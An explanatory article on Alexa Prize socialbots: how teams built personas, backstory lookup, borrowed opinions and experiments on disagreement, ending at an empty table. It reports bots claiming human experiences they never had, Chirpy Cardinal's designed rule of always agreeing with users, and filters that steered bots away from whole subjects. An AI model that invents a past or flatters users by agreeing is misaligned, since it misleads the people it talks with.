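# Opinions, backstories and human-like personas in Alexa Prize socialbots

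## What was the Alexa Prize, and why did its chatbots have personalities?

The Alexa Prize was an Amazon competition in which university teams built socialbots, chatbots for open-ended social conversation rather than for tasks like setting a timer. People spoke with them through Alexa, the voice assistant in Amazon's Echo speakers, and afterwards rated them from one to five stars. Many of the bots had tastes, opinions and something like a past. One was Gunrock, from the University of California, Davis, which won in 2018. In a sample conversation in *Gunrock* (Yu, Cohn and colleagues, 2019), the bot greets a returning user by name, brings up films, and says, "I recently watched Crazy Rich Asians because someone told me it was hilarious." The user suggests A Star Is Born. Gunrock says it remembers watching that one too, and when the user gives the film ten out of ten, it replies that the music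 stood out. The user agrees and goes on to praise Bradley Cooper.

Gunrock is software and had watched neither film. It had introduced itself as an Alexa Prize socialbot at the start of the conversation, so the user had good reason to know this. The team wrote the bot's lines by hand, and it wrote lines like these partly because of how Amazon ran the competition.

### How the competition worked

Amazon announced the prize in September 2016. In the AWS News Blog post *First Annual Alexa Prize*, it offered up to $2.5 million for the first year, including $500,000 for the team with the best bot and another $1 million for that team's university if the bot could converse "coherently and engagingly" with people for 20 minutes. By the second round, the goal also included a rating of at least 4 out of 5, according to *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Khatri, Pan and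 colleagues, 2018).

A user started by saying "Alexa, let's chat". Ram, Gabriel and colleagues (2018), in *Conversational AI*, Amazon's account of the first round, describe what came next. Alexa played a short message about the competition and then connected the user to one of the bots at random, without naming it. Every bot opened with the same phrase: "Hi, this is an Alexa Prize socialbot". Amazon kept the bots anonymous so that ratings would be unbiased, which meant that a bot was free to name its favourite film but not the university that had built it. The user could stop at any time, and Alexa would then ask:

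"How do you feel about speaking with this socialbot again?"

The user could answer with one to five stars and add a spoken comment for the team. Amazon had planned to accept only whole numbers, but allowed fractions because many people gave answers like "three and a half". The question barely changed. Hu, Liu and colleagues give the same wording for 2021 in *Further Advances in Open Domain Dialog Systems in the Fourth Alexa Prize*, and the Gunrock team's version differs only in using "talking to" instead of "speaking with". The question was whether the user would like to come back, so a bot could earn five stars for being good company while getting its facts wrong. It is also unclear how much such a score can reveal about any single feature of a bot.

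Users knew they were talking to a machine, and Amazon wanted them to have the best conversation they could. Ram and colleagues explain that they decided against the Turing test, in which a machine succeeds if people cannot tell it from a human.

Early in the first round, Amazon sent more users to the bots with higher average ratings, and evened out the traffic only for the semifinals. Ratings then largely determined which bots reached the final. According to Hakkani-Tür (2018), in *Introduction to Alexa Prize 2018 Proceedings*, two finalists in 2018 qualified on users' scores. Amazon chose a third, weighing those scores together with its judges' ratings, the range of topics, the accuracy of the replies and the scientific merit of the team's paper. Hakkani-Tür reports in *Alexa Prize Socialbot Grand Challenge* that in 2020 three finalists qualified on users' scores and Amazon chose two more.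 For the 2023 round, Amazon's *SocialBot Grand Challenge Rules* define the measure as the mean rating over the last fourteen days of the semifinals, with places for the top two bots and up to three more at Amazon's discretion.

In the 2018 finals, one person talked to the bot while three others judged, and the clock stopped when a majority of the judges thought the conversation should end. Each judge then rated the bot from one to five stars. This small panel picked the winner from finalists that the public had a large say in choosing.

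A team that wanted to get that far had good reason to try anything that might make users want to return, and it could quickly find out whether a change had worked. Amazon sent the teams ratings every day. From 2018 it also gave them CoBot, a software toolkit that let a team split users between two versions of its bot. Hu and colleagues note that in 2021 all nine teams set aside part of their traffic for experiments that did not affect their ranking.

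### The five rounds

| Round | Opened to the public | Finals | Teams | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2017 | November 2017 | 16 | Sounding Board, University of Washington |
| 2 | May 2018 | November 2018 | 8 | Gunrock, University of California, Davis |
| 3 | December 2019 | July 2020 | 10 | Emora, Emory University |
| 4 | January 2021 | July 2021 | 9 | Alquist, Czech Technical University |
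| 5 | March 2023 | August 2023 | 9 | GauchoChat, University of California, Santa Barbara |

No bot reached the goal. Sounding Board won the first final with an average rating of 3.17 and conversations averaging 10 minutes 22 seconds. Emora came much closer in 2020 with a rating of 3.81, while the runner-up scored 3.17, according to *Emory University Wins Alexa Prize Socialbot Grand Challenge*, a report by the trade outlet Voicebot. The goal remained unmet in 2023, and Amazon Science was still describing the $1 million grant as one for the first team to reach it.

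Conversations outside the finals were much shorter. Khatri and colleagues put the median in 2018 at 2 minutes 18 seconds. Gabriel, Liu and colleagues report in *Further Advances in Open Domain Dialog Systems in the Third Alexa Prize* that one in ten conversations with the best bot of the third round ran past 14 minutes. But a typical user stayed for only a couple of minutes, so a bot had to be interesting and show whatever character it had in that time.

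For the 2023 round, the opening phrase became "Alexa, open Alexa Prize", and users with a screen could now see pictures and text. In *Advancing Open Domain Dialog*, Johnston, Flagg and colleagues (2023) report that large language models moved from a supporting role in the bots to the main one. The finals took place on 2 August. Amazon also added a separate prize for scientific innovation, and on 29 August it chose Stanford's Chirpy Cardinal as the winner. Voicebot reported the results a month later in *UCSB and Stanford Win Top Alexa Prize Socialbot Grand Challenge 5 Awards* (2023).

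That appears to have been the last socialbot round. Amazon had already widened the programme beyond casual conversation in 2021, according to Amazon Science's *Alexa Prize has a new home*. That year it launched the TaskBot challenge, for assistants that guide people through jobs with several steps, and the SimBot challenge, for virtual assistants that help with real-world tasks. In 2025 it ran the Nova AI Challenge, a contest on secure software development in which five university teams built safe AI assistants and five built bots to attack them (*Amazon Nova AI Challenge*, 2025). Czech Technical University had entered every socialbot round, and CTU (2025) treats the Nova challenge as the same competition under a new name. A second Nova challenge, on software agents, had its finals scheduled for September 2026, according to the Association for Computational Linguistics' *Call for Proposals*.

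### From speech to reply

Amazon provided the speech recognition and the synthesised voice, and the teams built the software in between. When a user spoke, Amazon's speech recognition sent the socialbot a transcript without punctuation or capital letters, along with scores for its reliability. The bot then had to work out what the user meant. *Gunrock*, the 2018 competition report by Chen, Yu and colleagues, describes how their bot of the same name split the words into sentences, picked out names and topics, and classified each sentence as, say, a question or an opinion. The bot also corrected likely mishearings, changing "secure holiday" to "obscure holidays" if it had just proposed that subject. A dialogue manager next chose a module, the part of the bot responsible for one topic or one kind of reply. If a user had just finished reading Harry Potter, for example, it would choose the books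 module. The module then produced a reply, which in Gunrock meant filling the blanks in a sentence the team had written in advance. Other bots had several modules propose replies and then ranked them, and some used neural generation, in which a trained language model writes the reply word by word. Finally, Amazon's synthesised voice spoke the reply.

A bot built this way has no character unless its designers give it one. The film and sports modules hold separate material, so the bot can easily sound like two different speakers when a user moves between those topics. Teams gave their bots personas partly to prevent this. A persona was a single set of tastes, a manner and an account of itself that the bot kept whichever module was answering. Yu and colleagues modelled Gunrock on a positive, outgoing woman interested in science and technology, and tried to keep that persona consistent across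 all its topics.

### Why the teams added personas

Consistency explains why a bot should have one persona and not several, but the Gunrock team had a separate reason for giving the persona human experiences, such as going to the cinema. Chen and colleagues argue that people are used to talking to one another, and that most will carry their habits and expectations over to a machine. They cite Cortana, Microsoft's voice assistant. Users soon learned that Cortana could not handle social talk, yet 30% of what they said to it was social. The team concluded that one way to build a better bot was to imitate how people communicate.

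The idea behind this is that people apply social rules to computers even though they know they are dealing with computers. It is older than voice assistants and takes its usual name from a 1994 paper by Clifford Nass, Jonathan Steuer and Ellen Tauber, Computers Are Social Actors. Yu and colleagues use it to interpret the behavior of their users, who took an interest in Gunrock's background and told the bot more about themselves in return. Amazon had similar ambitions. Johnston and colleagues write of wanting systems that communicate "like a human participant at a cocktail party or a trusted friend".

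The argument has a gap, however. If people treat machines socially whatever the machine is like, a bot might be good company while talking as a machine. Gunrock's script had the bot talk this way only some of the time. In a dialogue that Chen and colleagues wrote to demonstrate the system, the bot says that it likes sports but is "unable to physically play", and that films have let it feel as if it had experienced being human. The bot doesn't claim to have a body or a human life in either line, but its remark about Crazy Rich Asians could have come from anyone.

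The teams also suspected that facts alone bored people, though they mostly implied this rather than stating it. Chen and colleagues criticized earlier systems, including Sounding Board, for handling requests for opinions badly. Gabriel and colleagues observe that by the third round, many teams wanted their bots to go beyond facts, and even beyond exchanging opinions, to personal conversation. One team, Tartan, had found that about 20% of utterances concerned personal experience, and stored facts such as film trivia are not much help in replying to those.

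Gunrock alternated between quotations, "experiences" and opinions of its own, and questions to the user. In the composed dialogue, the bot quotes Oscar Wilde, describes an "experience", and then asks for the user's favourite film. Later it names a favourite director and gives a reason. The team included opinions and experiences because it considered them "crucial for humanizing the bot".

Chen and colleagues present this as a belief, and they had little means of testing it in 2018 because they had put quick improvements ahead of randomised experiments. The average ratings they report for each module are at best weak evidence. News, which is heavy on information, scored 3.12, against 3.84 for films and 3.90 for animals, which fits the idea that information alone doesn't engage people. But the module for controversial opinions scored only 3.14, and the animal module relied a good deal on trivia.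 People may simply enjoy talking about animals more than about the news.

The most practical reason for a persona was that users kept asking the bots personal questions. Ram and colleagues cite "What's your favorite sport" as an example from a collection of common user remarks that Amazon gave the teams. Hu and colleagues link the personas of the 2021 bots to users who enjoyed talking about personal preferences and sometimes asked the bot for its own. A bot could not look up answers to questions like these. Gunrock sent factual questions to Evi, an Amazon service that could give LeBron James's age, but when Evi had no answer it returned a line such as "I don't have opinion on that", which was honest but gave the user little to respond to. So the Gunrock team wrote its own answers, more than a thousand by 2019. It also had to prepare for follow-up questions, because a user who hears that a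 bot likes basketball may well ask why.

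## How did a socialbot answer questions about itself?

A socialbot usually answered a personal question by looking up an answer its team had written in advance. Matching the question to the right answer was difficult because people can ask about a favourite sport, for example, in dozens of ways. The answers also had to agree with everything else the bot said about itself, much of which came from other modules.

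### How Gunrock found an answer

In the dialogue Chen and colleagues wrote to demonstrate Gunrock, the user says, "yeah spike jonze is a great director who's your favorite director". Gunrock first split this remark in two, then used hand-written patterns to check whether the user was asking for the bot's preference or opinion. The bot could leave its planned conversation about films at any point to answer a personal question, then return to the plan.

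The team built a service called Backstory to answer questions about the bot's background and tastes. It held a list of expected questions, each with an answer. Users seldom word a question exactly as the team did, so the service compared meanings using Google's Universal Sentence Encoder. As Cer, Yang and colleagues (2018) explain in *Universal Sentence Encoder*, this model turns English text into a vector, a list of numbers that has the same length for any text. The length is 512 numbers, according to *Intelligent Translation Memory Matching and Retrieval with Sentence Encoders* (2020). Sentences with similar meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions.

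Backstory turned the user's question into a vector and compared it with the vector of each prepared question. The comparison used the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b})=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i b_i}{\|\mathbf{a}\|\,\|\mathbf{b}\|}$$

Here **a** is the vector of the user's question, **b** is the vector of a prepared question, and *n* is 512. The length of **a**, written ‖**a**‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Backstory picked the prepared question that matched most closely and returned its answer. If the user then asked why, it could give a stored reason.

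This invented example shows the arithmetic using vectors of three numbers instead of 512. The team has prepared only three questions, and the answer to the first is "basketball". Two users ask questions that are not on the list.

| Prepared question | Its vector | "which sport do you like best" (4, 1, 5) | "which sport do you hate" (5, 0, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What's your favorite sport? | (3, 0, 4) | 0.99 | 0.93 |
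| Do you play any sports? | (1, 0, 0) | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| What's your favorite food? | (0, 3, 4) | 0.71 | 0.41 |

For the first user, the top score is (4×3 + 1×0 + 5×4) divided by (√42 × 5), or 32/32.4, which is about 0.99. The bot says "basketball", which is a sensible answer. The second user asks which sport the bot hates. The team has not prepared an answer to that, and the nearest question is still the one about a favourite sport, at 0.93, because both ask how the bot feels about a sport. So the bot says "basketball" again. If the user asks why, the bot will explain what it likes about basketball.

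A minimum score would be the obvious safeguard, but Chen and colleagues don't mention one, and it would be hard to set. A threshold of 0.95 would prevent this mistake but would also reject any valid paraphrase that scored 0.94.

Such confusions did occur in practice. In *Alquist 3.0*, Pichl, Marek and colleagues (2020) checked 100 conversations with the previous version of Czech Technical University's bot for replies that made no sense. They attributed 28% of the errors to the component that classified what the user wanted. In their example, composed from patterns in the real conversations, a user asks "how old are you" and the bot takes this for "how are you". That version of Alquist used a trained classifier rather than Gunrock's method, but it also had trouble distinguishing questions that look similar but need different answers.

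Gunrock's successor dealt better with questions it couldn't answer. In *Gunrock 2.0*, Liang, Chau and colleagues (2020) describe a single question handler that served all the topic modules. It tried the backstory database first and then Evi, Amazon's service for factual questions. If neither had an answer, the bot reworded the user's question to say that it didn't know, so "What is my mother's name?" got the reply "I don't know what your mother's name is." The last resort was a stock line such as "Good question, I haven't thought about that before." The handler must have had some way to tell when no prepared question was close enough, but Liang and colleagues don't say what it was.

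The newer bot also treated "what about you?" as a separate kind of question and answered it according to the current topic. Comparing sentences doesn't help much with this question, because its meaning depends on what the bot has just asked.

### The character in the answers

Yu and colleagues report that the Gunrock database contained a thousand or so answers, but included reasons only for its answers to roughly 250 questions. A user who kept asking "why?" could easily reach an answer that had no reason.

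Yu and colleagues refer to their outgoing, science-loving character as "her" but don't explain why they made it a woman. The reason may be that the bots spoke through Alexa, whose standard voice sounds female. The team behind Athena, the bot from the University of California, Santa Cruz, also called Athena "she" and "her", even though they had decided that it was a robot.

The interest in science has a clearer use, as one exchange in Yu and colleagues' paper shows. A user asks whether Gunrock likes Jeopardy, the American quiz show, and Gunrock says it does, "especially when Watson competed". Watson was the IBM computer that beat two of the show's champions in 2011. When the user asks why, Gunrock says it is impressed by what a supercomputer can do.

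This answer suits a machine well because it shows a little loyalty to another machine and doesn't require the bot to have a body or a childhood. But a person who liked computers could say the same thing. Making the character a technology enthusiast let the team write lines that worked whether users thought of the bot as a machine or played along with it as a person, which is much harder to do when the topic is a favourite meal.

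### Keeping the story straight

A database like Gunrock's determines what the bot says when someone asks it a direct question. The rest of the time, the topic modules supplied its lines. Gunrock's film and book modules, for instance, had their own prepared opinions and experiences. In the demonstration dialogue, the bot volunteers that its favourite actor is Leonardo DiCaprio. If another user asks for its favourite actor, the answer may come from Backstory, so someone has to make sure the two answers match.

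Gunrock had eleven topic modules by 2019, and other socialbots were also built from separate parts. Gabriel and colleagues note that in several third-round bots, each topic could have its own dialogue manager. This was a sensible way to divide the work, because one student could improve the music module without breaking the sports module, but it made a persona harder to keep consistent. Suppose one student writes a travel module in which the bot is afraid of flying, and another writes a holiday module in which it looks forward to a flight. Each line makes sense within its own module, but the two conflict, and neither student has any particular reason to read the other's work.

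Software can't easily find such clashes because contradictory lines may have no words in common. "I've never had a pet" conflicts with "my cat loves that song", but a search for one will not turn up the other. Gunrock kept the modules' response templates in one central store, but this was mainly to prevent repetition, and finding contradictions takes an editor. Chen and colleagues thank two people for helping to revise the templates, and their work may have done more for the bot's consistency than any of the software. Yu and colleagues call a coherent profile a critical challenge for social chatbots, but they don't measure how often Gunrock contradicted itself.

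A software fault could make Gunrock 2.0 express a taste that nobody had chosen for it and that its backstory might contradict. When a module crashed just after a user had said they liked something, the bot's error message was "Awesome, I like that too. I guess we have similar tastes". Replies from language models carried the same risk, and the team filtered out lines such as "I like to eat at home with my wife".

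### How other teams stored a persona

Alana, a 2017 finalist from Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh, handled questions about itself by giving priority to a component called Persona. *An Ensemble Model with Ranking for Social Dialogue* (Papaioannou, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2017) describes Alana as a collection of smaller bots that each proposed a reply. Persona was a set of hand-written rules, meant mainly to keep tastes, such as a liking for certain music, consistent from one turn to the next. For most replies, Alana scored the proposals and used the best, but Persona was on a short list of bots that took priority. Alana used Persona's answer whenever there was one, unless the quiz game, the fact collection or the weather bot had also produced an answer.

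Persona's priority mattered because the scoring system rated replies on how well they suited the conversation and had no record of what the bot was supposed to like. Another of the bots was adapted from an existing chatbot, Rosie, and a ready-made chatbot can easily contain answers about itself that were written for a different character. Putting Persona first kept those answers out, at least for the questions its rules covered.

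Athena answered questions about its backstory by matching patterns in their wording. The team wrote patterns for common questions about favourites, such as "what is your favorite TV series?", and curated the answers (Harrison, Juraska and colleagues, 2020, *Athena*). The modules with persona answers ran on every turn, so a user could interrupt any topic with a personal question. In the team's tests, Athena's classifier found 98% of the personal questions, and 97% of the questions it labelled as personal were personal.

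Pattern matching and Gunrock's method, which chooses the nearest prepared question, fail in different ways. If no pattern fits, the backstory module has no answer and another part of the bot has to reply, perhaps by changing the subject. Gunrock's method always produces an answer, but sometimes the wrong one. Which failure is worse probably depends on the user. Both methods share the weakness that Khatri and colleagues saw in the rule-based and retrieval systems of 2018, which gave coherent replies but coped badly with the variety of things people said.

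Athena's team also had a rule that the bot should know it was a robot and claim only the kinds of experience that an Alexa device could have. The rule is convenient for a group of writers because anyone can check a line against it without knowing what the others have written, whereas each writer would have to learn a human biography. *Let's Get Personal* (Bowden and Walker, 2023) reports that crowdworkers supplied questions and answers for the bot, of which the team kept 635 pairs. The workers had answered as human beings, so the team edited the answers to make them realistic for an Echo device. When the subject was food, for example, Athena would remind users that it could only "eat electricity".

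But the rule could not stop Athena from having too many favourites. The bot deliberately switched between modules within a topic, and one module picked popular names from a database of facts to keep the conversation going. In a sample conversation, Athena says, "One of my favorite musicians is P!nk". The words "one of" avoid a contradiction if the backstory lists a different favourite.

Pichl and colleagues went furthest in trying to prevent contradictions. They stored the tastes of their bot, Alquist 3.0, as separate facts in a knowledge graph, a database in which each entry links two things by a named relation, such as *likes*, *hates*, *hasFavorite* or *hasOpinion*. To answer a question about its favourite film, the bot had to recognise that the user was asking an open question, that it concerned the bot, and that it was about a favourite film. It then looked up the entry and put the result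 into a sentence template, changing the bot's name to "I". In the team's sample dialogue, the answer is "My favorite movie is Matrix." If the graph had no entry, the bot apologised for not knowing.

With this design, a team records a taste once, and every reply built from the graph agrees with it. The bot also stored what it learned about the user in the same form, so it could connect the user's facts with its own. When a user in another sample asks how many siblings it has, Alquist says it has none and adds, "You have three siblings, right?" However, a sentence pattern that has to work for any film or singer is unlikely to produce a remark as specific as Gunrock's about Watson.

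### What people asked

Athena's designers found out what users wanted to know about the bot by having it ask them. Near the start of a conversation, after several other questions, it would say, "Is there anything you want to know about me?" Excluding hostile users and replies garbled by speech recognition, Bowden and Walker found that more than 90% of the questions were about Athena's life and opinions. The invitation encouraged personal questions, so the figure doesn't measure how often people would have asked them unprompted, but many users were willing to treat the bot as if it had a life. Teams had an interest in answering well, since users who asked Gunrock more questions of this kind also tended to give it higher ratings.

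Bowden and Walker print sixteen examples of users' questions. Several are about the bot's favourites, such as a book, a video game, a superhero, or "food and color". Others are questions people ask a new acquaintance, such as the bot's name and age, whether it has friends or pets, and what it does in its free time. One user asks whether "robots and stuff like you" have birthdays, and another asks, "do you ever get lonely". Some would have been hard to anticipate, including whether the bot would rather be a strawberry or a cantaloupe.

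Questions about favourites are the easiest to handle, but if a user asks for a favourite food and colour together, a service that returns the nearest prepared question will answer only one part. Questions about friends and loneliness are harder because the writer must first decide whether the bot is supposed to be a person or a machine, which isn't necessary when choosing its favourite colour.

Athena's team had made that decision, but their bot's answers were still inconsistent. In a conversation that Bowden and Walker reproduce, Athena says it wishes it had "more of a body" so that it could do fun things at the weekend. When the user asks its age shortly afterwards, Athena replies, "I like to think of myself as being 20 something."

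## Where did a socialbot's opinions come from?

A team could write down its bot's favourite film and food, but users had views on far more subjects than a few students could cover. For other subjects, teams borrowed opinions from other people. Gunrock used a large collection of debate topics, SlugBot used answers from paid crowd workers, and Stanford's Chirpy Cardinal used Twitter.

### Gunrock followed the majority

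Gunrock's collection held more than 71,000 debate topics and 460,000 opinions about them, according to Chen and colleagues. When a user made a statement or gave an opinion, the bot looked for the closest topic using the Universal Sentence Encoder, the same model that matched personal questions to its backstory. If the match was good and the stored opinions mostly leaned one way, Gunrock answered directly. If each side held between 40% and 60% of the opinions, it asked for the user's opinion and said it was still forming its own.

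If a user says that homework is a waste of time, Gunrock agrees when three quarters of the stored opinions do, but has no settled opinion when only 55% do.

The totals work out to an average of only six or seven opinions per topic. With seven opinions, a five-to-two split (71%) gives Gunrock a firm view and a four-to-three split (57%) leaves it undecided, so one person changing sides could determine whether it had an opinion. Some topics must have attracted many more opinions than the average, which would leave others with even fewer.

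A bot that sides with the majority on every question could also hold a combination of opinions that few people share. For example, most people may want lower taxes and most may want better-funded schools, even if few want both.

Gunrock's line about still forming an opinion was partly true. Chen and colleagues valued it as a way to "tread lightly on polarizing issues", but they also meant to collect users' answers and build a consensus from them, which would have become Gunrock's opinion. They planned a randomised comparison of the feature but report no results.

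### SlugBot paid for its opinions

SlugBot, Athena's predecessor, competed in 2018. Its designers wanted users to see it as a conversationalist "with her own views" (Bowden, Juraska and colleagues, 2019, *Entertaining and Opinionated but Too Controlling*). They used Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to collect more than 5,000 responses for the bot's conversational games. For the "would you rather" and hypothetical question games, each worker gave a choice and a reason for it.

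In one conversation, a user wants to talk about The Lord of the Rings, and SlugBot asks which of the female characters they would be. The user picks Arwen. SlugBot calls this an awesome choice but says it would rather be Tauriel, because the ring never tempted her as it tempted Galadriel. It adds that Galadriel's face in the temptation scene was a jump scare that "stayed with me for years". Both the opinion and the memory came from a crowd worker, whom the scene presumably did frighten.

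Questions like this suit a bot because little depends on the answer. Both players in the game have to choose, so SlugBot could disagree with a user about Arwen without seeming rude. Bowden and colleagues also wanted to avoid a string of yes-or-no questions. Asking whether someone likes Slytherin, a school house in Harry Potter, gets a one-word reply, but asking them to choose between Slytherin and Gryffindor encourages them to explain.

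The team then ran a laboratory study with 16 people. After a long discussion of dinosaurs, one participant was impressed by an "in-depth and opinionated response" and thought it made the bot seem more intelligent. This was the effect the team wanted, though it was a single comment.

A choice and a reason from the same worker usually fit together. But another worker with quite different tastes might answer the next question, so this method did little to give the bot a consistent character.

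When the team reused the questions for Athena, it dropped the weaker ones and edited the answers to suit a robot. After asking users which food they would live on for life, Athena gives an answer that begins "If I was a human" and chooses sweet potatoes. *Athena 2.0* (2023) reports that in two randomised comparisons with live users, conversations with these questions lasted longer and received higher ratings. But the questions offered users both a game and an opinion, and the comparisons can't show which of the two they liked.

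### Chirpy Cardinal searched Twitter

Chirpy Cardinal first competed in the 2019–20 round and finished second. Its designers describe it in *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (Paranjape, See and colleagues, 2020). They considered exchanging opinions a core part of small talk, and thought that a bot with opinions would have a stronger personality and be easier to relate to.

The team needed reasons as well as likes and dislikes, so they searched a stream of tweets for sentences containing "I", one of seven verbs or phrases such as "love", "adore" or "hate", a topic, the word "because" and a reason, in that order. The search produced 900,000 tweets, from which the team approved 1,012 reasons by hand, covering 109 popular topics.

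The opinions covered harmless topics such as animals, foods, films, days of the week and working from home. Even the reasons for disliking something had to be good-natured. Strangers wrote the opinions, but the team still greatly influenced the bot's character by choosing which ones to reject.

Chirpy's team deliberately collected both positive and negative opinions. Gunrock told every user that its favourite actor was Leonardo DiCaprio, but Chirpy could be for or against cats, depending on how the team had set up the conversation. In one of the researchers' examples, Chirpy comes to like cats because they are "very independent", and in another it doesn't see their appeal because they are "too independent".

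### A conversation about cats

Paranjape and colleagues wrote sample dialogues to show how the opinion module worked. In one, the user asks to talk about cats. Cats are on the approved list, so the module takes over and asks whether the user likes them. The user says cats are a favourite. The bot uses a sentiment classifier, which labels text as positive or negative, to recognise this as a yes.

Chirpy asks what the user likes most about cats, and the user mentions their independence. The bot says this makes sense, but then says, "I'm not a big fan of cats actually", and complains that they don't respect its personal space. It asks whether they can agree on this, and the user concedes the point. The complaint is odd because Chirpy is software and has no body. If it came from the Twitter collection, like the module's other reasons, it was originally written by someone who had a cat.

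The bot then asks about dogs. The user likes them, and Chirpy replies "Me too!" and explains that dogs love you back no matter what. Chirpy would also have agreed if the user had disliked dogs. The team wanted people to enjoy the conversation overall, so they programmed the module to follow the first topic with a related one and always take the user's side on it.

Throughout the exchange, the module also checked whether the user was losing interest. If a reply had fewer than four words and no expression of agreement such as "same" or "me too", another module took over.

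### Did users mind disagreement?

The team suspected that a bot had to disagree occasionally to have "a convincing and individual personality". To test this, they assigned each conversation one of three policies for the first topic. They then asked users, "Would you like to continue sharing opinions?" and measured the share who said yes.

| Policy | What Chirpy did | Share of traffic | Continuation rate |
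|---|---|---|---|
| Always agree | Took the user's side and gave reasons | 50% | 0.587 ± 0.009 |
| Listen, then disagree | Asked for the user's reason, then gave its own reason for disagreeing | 30% | 0.587 ± 0.013 |
| Disagree, then come round | Disagreed at once, asked for the user's reason, then changed sides | 20% | 0.527 ± 0.035 |

The intervals are 95% confidence intervals, as Chi, Paranjape and colleagues (2022) specify in a second paper called *Neural Generation Meets Real People*, about the following year's bot.

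Listening and then disagreeing did no measurable harm. The top two policies had almost identical rates, and the intervals are consistent with a true difference of at most about one and a half percentage points in either direction. The policy of eventually agreeing with the user did six points worse. Combining the intervals puts that gap between about two and ten points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

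Paranjape and colleagues conclude that disagreement can be "a positive and stimulating part of a conversation" if the bot handles it well. Their results support only the weaker claim that users tolerated disagreement, since users whose bot disagreed with them were no keener to continue than users whose bot agreed. The experiment didn't test the idea that prompted it, because nobody asked users whether the bot had a convincing personality.

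Disagreeing and then coming round may have gone badly because people dislike a bot that gives in so easily, or because they dislike hearing an objection before they have explained themselves. The policy differs from listening first in both respects, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right. A fourth version, in which Chirpy disagreed at once and stuck to its view, would have helped to separate them.

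Judging by the widths of the intervals, users gave about 13,000 answers under constant agreement and 5,900 under listening first, but only about 820 under coming round, which had 20% of the traffic and should have produced several thousand. The team may have run that policy for a shorter time. Or many users may have left the module before the bot could ask them about continuing, perhaps because their short replies made another module take over. In that case, the rate of 0.527 describes only the people who stayed, and the policy may have been less popular than it looks.

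Finally, a user who is willing to continue a conversation may still rate it poorly, for example if the bot later mishears several questions. Conversations that used the opinion module more tended to get higher ratings, but that finding comes from a separate analysis in which the team did not randomly assign users to the module.

### Staying away from controversy

Chirpy's approved list left out the subjects people argue about most, partly because of Amazon's rules. Ram and colleagues report that in the first round, bots would suggest other topics when a user brought up a subject such as sex. The later rules covered much more. *CASPR* (2021), a paper about another competing bot, lists twelve areas, including politics, religion, law, medicine, alcohol and "society", in which teams had to filter out potentially sensitive remarks.

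Turning a rule like this into software is difficult. CASPR's designers drew up a list of sensitive phrases, but it blocked so many innocent remarks that they spent most of their effort loosening it, for example by letting all factual questions through. The team behind Tartan, Carnegie Mellon's bot, tried to train a classifier to recognise controversial content and failed, because what counts as controversial varies so much between topics. *Tartan* (2018) gives the example of a Nintendo forum, where talking about PlayStation might cause trouble, although Chirpy's designers counted games among their harmless topics.

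Teams had good reasons to be careful. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), which comes from outside the competition, points out that taking either side of a controversial topic can upset people who hold a very different opinion. Following the majority, as Gunrock did, can still upset people in the minority. Paranjape and colleagues, who took their bot's opinions from Twitter, also wanted to avoid a repeat of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that posted racist messages there in 2016 after users provoked it.

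Gunrock's ratings seem to offer only weak support for caution. Its controversial-opinion module averaged 3.14, the second-lowest score among twelve modules, though it rose to 3.28 in the last week of the data. The average came from only 554 turns, compared with 56,568 for films. Each turn was given the rating of the whole conversation, so fewer than 554 people contributed to the score. Users who raise divisive subjects with a chatbot may also be trying to provoke it, and might have given a low rating anyway.

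In an earlier analysis, the Gunrock team had also linked religion and gossip to low ratings, and it adjusted the bot to steer away from them. The team found low ratings linked to words such as "robots" and "dog" too, but it noticed that many users wanted to talk about technology and animals, so it improved the modules for those topics. Animals became Gunrock's highest-rated topic. Religion may also have received low ratings because the bot discussed it badly, but the team could not find out while the bot avoided the subject.

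Avoidance also has drawbacks. In *Assessing Political Prudence of Open-domain Chatbots*, Bang, Lee and colleagues (2021) say chatbots mainly deal with politics by changing the subject, which they call safe but evasive and less engaging. Paranjape and colleagues regretted that their strict filters ruled out sincere conversation about difficult subjects. They thought users were "quite resilient to conflict", but their evidence came from disagreements about things like cats, and people may be much less resilient to disagreements about abortion.

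Chi and colleagues stopped their bot from treating certain racial, religious and other identity terms as topics because they thought these were unlikely to lead to a good conversation. They acknowledge in their ethics statement that a badly designed list of this kind can marginalise communities. A user who wanted to talk about their own religion, for example, might find the bot much less willing to discuss it than other topics.

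### What does the bot's agreement mean?

When a friend says they like dogs, you learn something about them and can guess what they would say to somebody else. Chirpy's "Me too!" shows only that the bot has registered a positive answer. It matters less that Chirpy borrows the user's opinion than that it isn't committed to it, because people also pick up many of their opinions from others but usually keep them for longer than one conversation.

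A defender of Chirpy could reply that small talk often works this way. People agree about the weather to be friendly, and nobody asks whether they mean it. Some of Chirpy's opinions likewise just acknowledged what the user had said and led into the next topic. In an example from Stanford AI Lab's *chirpy cardinal*, a blog post about the bot, the opinion module supplies the line "I also like avocados", and the Wikipedia module then offers to talk about the history of avocados.

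This is a reasonable defence of the bot as pleasant company, but it is hard to reconcile with the team's hope for an individual personality, because a bot that adopts the user's taste on every second topic has little taste of its own. It is a separate question whether calling the result an opinion is also dishonest.

Chirpy agreed so readily because its designers had written a rule that made it agree, but more recent language models can drift towards agreement without one. In *DEBATE* (2025), opinions converged more strongly in groups of models playing human roles than in groups of people, although further training brought the models closer to human behaviour.

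By 2021, Chirpy could also voice opinions that nobody had held before. For an actor, the team might write an unfinished sentence such as "I love how [actor] acted in [film], especially their...". A language model then completed it using about three sentences the bot had retrieved from Wikipedia. The designers had thus decided in advance that Chirpy would love the performance, and the model generated the reason. In Chi and colleagues' example, Chirpy loves how Keanu Reeves acted in The Matrix, especially his "ability to freeze time".

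## What experiences did socialbots claim to have had?

Besides giving opinions, socialbots told users about things they had supposedly done, such as going for a walk, catching up with friends or watching basketball live. Designers can give a bot a preference for dogs over cats, in a thin sense, by storing that answer, but they can't give it a past experience in the same way.

Other claims are harder to judge. For *Robots-Dont-Cry*, Gros, Li and Yu (2022) showed crowd workers about 900 short exchanges between a person and a machine, and asked whether the machine could "truthfully say" its line. A chatbot can say "that movie made me cry", for example, but the claim would be false. By this test, the socialbots' claims fall into roughly four kinds.

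| Kind of claim | Example | Bot | Could it be true? |
|---|---|---|---|
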